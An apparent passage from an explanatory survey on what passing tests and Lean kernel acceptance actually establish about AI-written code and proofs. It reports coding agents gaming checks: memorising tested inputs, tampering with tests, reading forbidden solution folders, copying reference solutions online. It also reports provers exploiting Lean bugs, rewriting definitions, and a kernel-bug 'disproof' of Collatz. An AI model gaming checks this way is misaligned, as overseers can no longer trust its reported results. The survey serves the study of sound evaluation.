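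A passed test suite is much weaker evidence when the proposer learns which inputs failed, because it can add a special case for each one. This corrects at most k inputs out of perhaps billions, so ε hardly changes, but the chance of passing rises to 100%. Adding more fixed tests only makes the list of special cases longer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "compiler" written by a coding agent was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

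### How often wrong programs pass

Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on a third collection of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, where 24.0% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong, compared with 21% on CodeContests and 64.5% on TACO. Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, had similar rates on all three.

Researchers have tried to fix such suites by adding tests. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded the tests for HumanEval about eightyfold and exposed many wrong programs that had passed. Stroebl and colleagues used these larger suites in their resampling experiments. In 2025, UTBoost added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches, or proposed code changes, that had wrongly passed, a figure that *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites.

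*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified, a subset screened by engineers, accept an incorrect patch. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. It appeared to succeed on 14 tasks, and the first version of the study gave the 28.5% figure that papers including the one by Arunkumar and colleagues cite. Rajan then compared the patches with the reference fixes and corrected the figure in the November version, because on three of the 14 tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix.

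According to the same version, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks on average, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Rajan counts a patch as an exploit if it behaves differently from the reference fix on any tested input, and some of these differences may be harmless. On 21.8% of tasks, the difference appeared on an input that the bug report described. The attacker also saw part of the reference fix, and without it the success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

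Even when a task's tests would accept a wrong patch, most of the patches submitted may be correct. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore examined 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks. For each attempt, a language model compared the code with the task's requirements and wrote tests for any that the code seemed to violate. It kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and another model checked that the task required the behavior being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong. In one, the official tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and the model's code passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it invalid.

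The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tests written by hand to avoid such weaknesses. Rajan also audited DeepSWE. Two model reviewers both judged 47 of the 1,344 passing patches wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9%, which Rajan treats as a lower bound. The two audits used different attempts, but most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as wrong. In Rajan's audit, 40% of the passing patches gave a different answer from the reference on something the instructions covered. Since both audits relied on language models to judge the patches, the true rate on DeepSWE could be anywhere between 0.9% and 43.5%.

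### Learning only from failures

If a pass is unreliable but a failure proves that a program is wrong, a model can be trained only on the failures. Xu and colleagues do this with Negative-Only Policy Optimization, which makes rejected answers less likely but doesn't reward accepted ones. It therefore never directly reinforces a wrong answer that was accepted.

Penalizing a wrong answer doesn't show the model which answer to give instead, so the penalty fades once an answer becomes less likely than under the original model. The penalty also depends on how many answers to the same question passed. If 4 of 16 passed, each failure receives a quarter of the full penalty, and if none passed, the model learns nothing from the question.

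Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLVR, which rewards every pass. The table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems for which Qwen3-4B wrote at least one correct program in a given number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Failures only | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

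Learning only from failures barely improved the model's first attempt, but the model could solve many more problems if it kept trying. Ordinary RLVR greatly improved the first attempt, but after 512 attempts the model had solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The gains from learning from failures also carried over to three other problem sets, where the model solved an average of 29.5% within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% after ordinary RLVR.

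These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody knows which one. A user with only the public tests would have to choose among the passing programs, some of which are wrong. That user may be better off with ordinary RLVR, while someone with a stricter final check can benefit from the extra variety.

The method also needs enough failures to learn from. When Qwen3-8B checked its own answers to a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it caught only 9% of the wrong ones, and ordinary RLVR did slightly better than the method on that set.

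### Tests that reject correct programs

Learning from failures assumes that a failed test proves a program wrong, but in many real suites it doesn't. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not reliably solved. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the task description never mentioned.

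One set of tests for the code-checking tool Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention this name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug in SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Still, these tasks had passed an earlier review meant to remove tasks with unfair tests. According to *RoboBugBench*, that review flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 original tasks for this problem.

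OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they check too little. It suggests that some tests are too strict because programmers wrote many of them to check one particular change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do.

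In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails, meaning A and G are the same set. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state, and in 34, the tests were too weak or checked incidental details. Most of the others had problems with the grading setup.

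After each change to a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a new solution from the revised text. The change was kept only if this solution passed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it can't reveal tests that accept wrong work. Rajan later tried to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and succeeded on 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

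A benchmark score can be right by accident when tests err in both directions. If 10% of a model's attempts are wrong but pass, and another 10% are correct but fail, the pass rate equals the success rate even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

### Exploiting gaps and tampering with tests

A coding agent can pass a test suite without doing the task by handling only what the tests check. It can also alter the tests, interfere with the program that runs them, or find the answers. More tests help catch incomplete code, but they don't stop an agent that can change the tests or their results. Tampering is possible because the test environment allows it, and the remedy is to restrict what the agent can access. The US standards agency NIST counts both tampering and writing code only for the tests as cheating on an evaluation, because the measurement depends on whether the solution violates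 the evaluator's intent.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gives an example of high test scores that didn't show whether the requested code worked. The researchers asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration app, which was supposed to use the library. In the 11 runs where agents used the tests while working, the app passed 221 or all 222. But in 7 of those runs, the app contained its own version of features such as sorting, while the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one of these runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

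In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries that passed only 148 to 189 tests. Access to the tests therefore helped the agents get the behaviour right, but the agents neglected the part of the request that the tests didn't cover. The experiment involved only one task and two agents, so it doesn't show how common this is.

Zhao and colleagues compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 larger tasks, such as building a database or an operating system. The tests agents could see checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Agents nearly always passed the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. The largest difference was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with one over 25,000 lines. More search did not reliably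 reduce the difference.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference reward hacking, but ordinary bugs in how features interact would also produce it. Weaker models had larger differences, as we would expect if the cause were often a lack of skill.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the task description. If a function should return 4, for example, a test might require 5. Correct programs fail, so any agent that passes has violated the description, either by tailoring its code to the tests or by tampering with them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in one version of the experiment, but 2.9% of similarly altered LiveCodeBench tasks.

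In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found that four more recent models passed between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks they tried. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for this kind of behaviour, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. Roth and colleagues also left reference solutions and tests in a folder with a note saying agents shouldn't explore it. After a general warning against unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files on 15.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 59.8%. Explicitly telling the models not to read the folder reduced these rates to 0% and 16.3%.

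How often coding agents cheat therefore depends on their opportunities and instructions as well as on the model. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report flawed tests instead of trying to pass them.

Restricting an agent's access is more dependable than giving it instructions. Dan and colleagues apply each agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests, so changes outside the patch don't affect the result. They also block network access except to the model. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and after they blocked access it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

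### Hidden tests

Hiding the tests makes it much harder to tailor a program to them. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding them reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance, though agents could still write special cases for the tests.

A hidden suite comes closer to meeting the assumption behind (1 − ε)ᵏ that the program is independent of the tests. This advantage shrinks if the proposer can repeatedly submit programs and see the results, or if training uses the hidden tests as a reward. The agents studied by Ma and colleagues saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not its code, but that was enough for them to concentrate on the tested behaviour.

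Hiding a test suite from the agent also doesn't make it more thorough. SWE-bench Pro hides its tests, yet Yao and colleagues judged 29.2% of the passing attempts on its original tasks to be wrong.

### Property-based tests

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for a violation. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck.

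Fresh inputs make a table of stored answers useless. If the tool picks them at random after the proposer has submitted the program, the (1 − ε)ᵏ calculation applies no matter how the proposer wrote the program. Freivalds' check on matrix products draws its random vector after receiving the product for the same reason. Running many more tests also takes little compute, and a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has practically no chance of passing a million random tests.

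But the guarantee covers only the kinds of inputs the tool generates. A tool that never generates very large arrays will not find the binary search bug described earlier, however long it runs.

The property may also be too weak. For leap years, we might require the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later. The function that gets 2000 wrong passes this check because it also gets 2400 wrong. Requiring exactly 97 leap years in every 400 years would catch the error, since that function finds only 96. But a function that puts the 97 leap years in the wrong places could still pass both checks.

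Tests often don't check that an agent made only the intended changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a report that a checker for an office task, in which an agent must delete a record, would accept an agent that also deleted unrelated records.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates the suite itself. A tester makes a small change to a correct program and checks whether any test fails. Removing the rule about 400 from a correct leap-year function leaves all three original tests passing, which shows that the suite needs a test for a year like 2000.

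*Veritas* (2026) applied mutation testing to DeepSWE by removing one piece of the reference solution at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. Removing single lines instead gave the same result on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the removed line was only a comment or documentation. Mutation testing in general has this weakness, because some changes don't make the program wrong and someone has to identify them.

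Rajan used a similar method to test programs that grade scientific results, giving them reference answers with deliberate errors. Five of 40 graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One was supposed to check the locations of certain optimal values, but it accepted a file with every location missing because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. An AI agent tried to exploit four of these five graders and failed on all four, so this method can reveal weaknesses that an attacker misses.

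Strengthening a test suite in advance can also miss the mistakes that agents actually make. Yao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS, which strengthens suites partly by adding tests that reject altered versions of the reference solution. On three benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the attempts that their full audit had judged wrong, while tests written after examining a sample of real attempts caught 72.4%. This supports the argument in *The Verification Horizon* that checks on coding agents must keep changing as the agents improve.

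New tests can also introduce errors. According to the full audit, only about half of the attempts rejected by the tests from that sample were wrong. The others were rejected mostly because the task descriptions were ambiguous. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close known loopholes, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct reference solution. Running each new test on the reference solution identifies these faulty tests, but a test that passes there can still reject a correct program that works differently.

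## What a Lean kernel's acceptance establishes

A user who relies on a proof instead of a test suite needs to know exactly what the checker has confirmed. In Lean, the checker is the kernel, a small program that verifies every step of a proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains the process with a small theorem about natural numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof derives a ≤ c from the two assumptions, and then a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ c.

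A person or a language model writes these steps as *tactics*, which are commands such as "use this lemma" or "simplify". Some tactics run long searches of their own. Lean executes them and assembles the results into a *proof term*, a single expression that contains every inference. For this theorem, the term is

`Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h1 h2)`

where h1 and h2 are the assumptions a ≤ b and b ≤ c.

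The kernel checks this term much as a compiler checks that a function meant for numbers doesn't receive text. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. `Nat.le_trans` takes a proof of x ≤ y and a proof of y ≤ z, and returns a proof of x ≤ z. Given h1 and h2, it returns a proof of a ≤ c. `Nat.le_succ_of_le` turns that into a proof of a ≤ c + 1, which is the theorem. If h1 and h2 were swapped, the types would no longer fit and the kernel would reject the term.

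A faulty tactic may build a wrong term, but the kernel rejects it. So the language model, the tactics and the rest of Lean's front end are part of the proposer, and only the kernel is the verifier.

Lean also compiles files that don't prove what they appear to prove. A writer can put the word `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean gives a warning but treats the statement as proved. A file can also declare new axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, ICML 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems. Its software flagged 199 unsound axioms in one of them, the 325-problem ProverBench. These axioms would let a prover cite a statement instead of proving it.

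Users can detect both tricks by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, since any placeholder appears in that list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms: the axiom of choice, a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as one. The list also shows whether a proof uses `native_decide`, a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Such a proof relies on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements.

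If a proof uses no placeholders or shortcuts, the kernel's acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. The kernel is a complete verifier for this property, as long as its code works as designed.

If the axioms contradicted each other, every statement would follow from them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Werner that makes such a contradiction unlikely. Werner showed how to translate a logic closely related to Lean's into standard set theory extended with assumptions about very large sets, so a contradiction in that logic would also give a contradiction in the extended set theory.

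### Training a prover against the kernel

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its work. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Nature Asia (2025) describes the score as equivalent to a silver medallist's. The developers published their method in *Nature* in November 2025.

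AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time by searching a tree of possible next steps. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, gives the reward as −1 for each step, which favours short proofs. When the search got stuck on a hard problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of that problem.

This training required far more Lean problems than people had written, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into 80 million formal statements, including many variations. But people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems.

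A translation error does little harm in training. If the language model mistranslates a problem, the result is still a Lean statement, and AlphaProof is still correctly rewarded for proving it. At worst, the system wastes time on statements that are trivial or impossible to prove. In the competition, the aim was to solve the original problems, so a proof of a mistranslated problem would have been wrong as a solution even though the kernel accepted it.

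In AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, a language model suggests additions to the diagram, such as an extra point, and a deduction engine derives new facts from the diagram using fixed rules of geometry. A useless suggestion slows the engine down but can't make it derive anything false, provided the rules are correct.

Writing Lean proofs has since become much easier for AI. By late October 2026, four models had solved every problem in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formal proof writing. The cheapest of the three leading models it names cost an average of $0.56 per problem.

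### Misstated theorems

In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean checked it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the risk that a formal statement won't match the intended theorem. A plausible version in Lean is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because a statement can be defined without being proved.

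The kernel can't accept a proof of this misstatement, so trying to prove it wastes effort but doesn't mislead anyone about Fermat's theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 benchmark problems whose statements were impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the kernel can accept a proof of it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a version of a problem that was easier than the one the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the misstatement until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. "Every whole number that is below 3 and above 5 is prime" is provable in Lean, because there are no such numbers.

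Lean's conventions can also make a statement mean something other than what a reader expects. Every function must return a value for every input, so dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. The familiar identity (a − b) + b = a therefore does not hold for all natural numbers in Lean. If a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3.

Such errors are common in the collections that researchers use to train and test provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched 13 versions of five of these collections for known traps. Their software flagged 4,833 possible problems, of which 398 were definite defects, such as false statements or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap, so these numbers don't give an error rate. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined one of the five in detail and found errors in about 40% of its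 formal statements.

Sometimes the Lean code leaves out the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who sees a paper with accepted Lean code attached could easily conclude that Lean had checked the main result.

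Comparing a formal statement with the intended one may also require reading a lot of code. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-reviewed mathematics. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

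Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that this statement is right. If a mistaken definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof can't rule out that mistake.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) proposes auditing Lean projects by having people check only the main statement and the definitions it relies on. They can skip the proof, including its lemmas, because if the kernel accepts the whole proof, a strange lemma can't make the main statement false.

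They applied this to a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The platform listed five of its ten projects as proved, but two of those five covered only special cases with particular constants. In a separate session, a language model working on an open part of the campaign produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, none of which settled its target. The number of accepted theorems is therefore a poor measure of progress.

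Language models can help compare statements, but they make mistakes in both directions. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged faithful were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors, so on that sample it behaved like a complete verifier, but it recognised only 52.4% of the faithful statements.

### The written proof and the Lean proof

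Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a Lean proof may therefore give no confidence in the written argument.

In one example, a chatbot was asked to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, and the claim is true, but the original written argument was still wrong.

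Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how such systems work. The AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't compare the proof with the written argument. If the written argument has a mistake, the AI has a strong incentive to find a different argument.

They found mismatches in a much more important result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. The announcement came with a long paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on a pressure term by a different method.

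Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The dispute is about which property the kernel's acceptance establishes. If the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the kernel is a complete verifier of the theorem's truth, but not of the written proof's correctness, because it can accept a Lean proof of a theorem whose written proof is incorrect.

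The principle that Mickus and Petkevičius use for their audits partly answers the criticism. The Navier–Stokes theorem doesn't depend on the stronger version of the lemma, because the Lean proof doesn't use it. But a mathematician who wanted to use the stronger version would have to check the paper's argument. Bastounis and colleagues also point out that mathematicians want proofs for the ideas and techniques in them, and few people will look for those in millions of lines of code.

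They also argue, more generally, that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and observes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does, and no algorithm can determine this for every equation. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it compiles even when n doesn't exist, which changes the meaning of the text.

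This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't show how often translators fail on real texts. A cautious translator could translate only when given a proof that n exists. It would reject some good texts, just as proof checkers reject some correct programs because of Rice's theorem.

Practical evidence also suggests that faithful translation is difficult. In spring 2026, Meta reported that AI had translated large parts of 26 textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations. According to Meta's paper, 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but a Lean user who examined the translation couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

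### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in a kernel's code can also make it accept a proof that its rules forbid. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with the help of AI. It passed both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

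*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean's official kernel handled definitions that refer to themselves through another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts these definitions into a simpler form before checking them. The conversion dropped any argument that the definition never used, so the kernel never checked whether that argument was valid. An invalid argument could then lead to a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement, including that the Collatz conjecture is wrong.

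Lean's front end would have caught the invalid argument, but the disproof sent the definition directly to the kernel. Nanoda did check the argument, but because of an unrelated bug it didn't verify the name of the type when an expression extracted one part of an object. The disproof exploited that bug with an expression placed in the one spot that the official kernel didn't check.

Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Lean's developers fixed the official kernel within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit. Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

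Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, draws two lessons from the incident. Paulson develops Isabelle, another proof assistant, and acknowledges that it has had similar bugs. One lesson is that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle, code outside the kernel builds complicated definitions like the one in the disproof from simpler principles, so mistakes in that code can't produce a false theorem.

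Paulson also argues that proof terms aren't worth the memory they use. In systems like Isabelle, a program can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's basic rules of inference, so there is no need to store the proof. The usual argument for storing it is that an independent program can recheck it. But Paulson knew of no case in which such a program had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and one of these programs, nanoda, had just failed to catch one.

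De Moura, who created Lean, defends independent checking. Passing both kernels took two different bugs, one of which had already been fixed. An attacker could also alter Lean's compiled files or its memory, but rechecking the stored proof in a separate process protects against this. After the incident, an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity found more programming mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't quite supply Paulson's missing example, but they show that a second kernel can reject what the first would accept.

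Still, two kernels protect less against a determined proposer than against accidents. An accidental error would rarely trigger bugs in both kernels, but the Collatz disproof combined bugs from both. Paulson's point about size is also strong, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic.

### Verified kernels

Another way to deal with kernel bugs is to prove that a kernel has none. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, began working on this in July. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a first attempt at a checker that justified each of its steps in a separate logic based on set theory. Like the certifying algorithms described earlier, it produced a certificate for each proof it accepted, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

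The checker that replaced it, con-leche, comes with one proof that covers everything it will accept. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof uses a model in set theory, in which each statement corresponds to a set and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. The set for "False" is empty. Since every proof that con-leche accepts corresponds to a member of the set for its statement, con-leche can never accept a proof of "False".

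This guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- The set theory used in the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel, which checked the consistency proof, didn't make a mistake on it.
- The compiler and supporting code that turn con-leche into a running program work correctly. The memory error that testing revealed in the verified zlib implementation was in code of this kind.

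To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Lean has included both since October 2026. Con-leche is fast despite being verified. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

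The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an important early use of these checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof by answering Buzzard's four questions:

| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
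| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem is the one in Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers examined the exported proof |

The statement is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. This takes only a few lines, so a mathematician can compare it with the original hypothesis in a few minutes, even though the proof has 17 million lines. The definitions it uses come from a library that people have reviewed.

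Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks on the day of the announcement. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche that supported it accepted all 1,468,418 declarations. The wrong rejection caused a delay of only a few hours.

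### Provers that found loopholes

Breitner writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He dismisses apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. But reports on provers trained with reinforcement learning suggest that his observation holds for the kernel but not for the software around it.

Lean's `apply?` tactic searches for a useful lemma. In older versions of Lean, it could leave a placeholder in a proof without triggering the usual warning, so the file would seem to compile even though the kernel hadn't accepted a proof of the theorem. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), DeepSeek's paper reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model released in 2025, exploited this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three supposed proofs that relied on it.

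Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, saw a larger effect while training a prover. Their reward checked that the code compiled and that the wording of the target theorem was unchanged. But the model could edit the rest of the file, and changing an earlier definition can give the same wording a different meaning. The pass rate rose sharply around the 80th training step.

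The researchers then wrote a stricter checker that looks for such tricks, and tested the model on 1,024 problems. At step 100, 97.6% of its proofs passed the original checks but only 27.9% passed the strict one, so the original checks had wrongly accepted about 71% of the proofs they passed. The tricks worked on many different problems, which fits the earlier hypothesis about why some accepted errors spread during training.

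Neither model got the kernel to accept a false theorem, so these cases don't contradict Breitner's remark if it concerns only kernel bugs. But the `apply?` bug was in Lean, and there is no sign that anyone asked the model to exploit it.

Wang and colleagues returned to step 80 and continued training with the strict checker as part of the reward. By step 96, 48.7% of proofs passed every check, compared with 27.9% for the model that had learned to cheat. However, 29% of the proofs that passed the original checks failed the strict one.

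## What is gained and lost by demanding proofs of programs

A theorem can be about a program, so a kernel like Lean's can check proofs of programs as well as proofs in mathematics. Proving such a theorem shows that whenever an input meets a *precondition*, the program returns an output that meets a *postcondition*. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition defines how the output must relate to the input.

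Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, specify a function that removes one element from a list. Counting positions from zero, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. For a list s of length n and a position k, the precondition is k < n. The postcondition has three clauses:

- The result has n − 1 elements.
- For every position i below k, result[i] = s[i].
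- For every other position i in the result, result[i] = s[i + 1].

A program can delete the element at position k from a list s of length n by joining the part before that position to the part after it. The two parts have k and n − k − 1 elements, so the result has n − 1. If i is below k, position i of the result lies in the first part and holds s[i]. Otherwise it lies i − k places into the second part, which starts with s[k + 1], so it holds s[i + 1]. This proof covers every list of every length because it never uses the particular numbers in the list. It does use the precondition, because the second part would have length −1 if k were equal to n.

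Proofs about programs with loops usually need an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For example, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) verify a function that reverses the digits of a number in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Each pass moves the last remaining digit to the end of the result, so for the input 123, the remaining digits and the result go through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that moving the remaining digits over in this way leads to the same final answer from every pair. When no digits remain, the result must be that answer. Claude Opus 5.5 came up with this invariant and proved the function correct in about two minutes.

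### The argument for proofs in coding benchmarks

In spring 2026, Amrollahi and colleagues argued that benchmarks for coding models should demand such proofs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A finite test suite leaves some inputs untested, so a wrong program can pass, and adding more tests doesn't change this.
2. Leading models pass nearly all the tests in several popular benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguish between models.
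3. Benchmarks influence how developers train models, so benchmarks that only use tests give developers little reason to teach models to write proofs.
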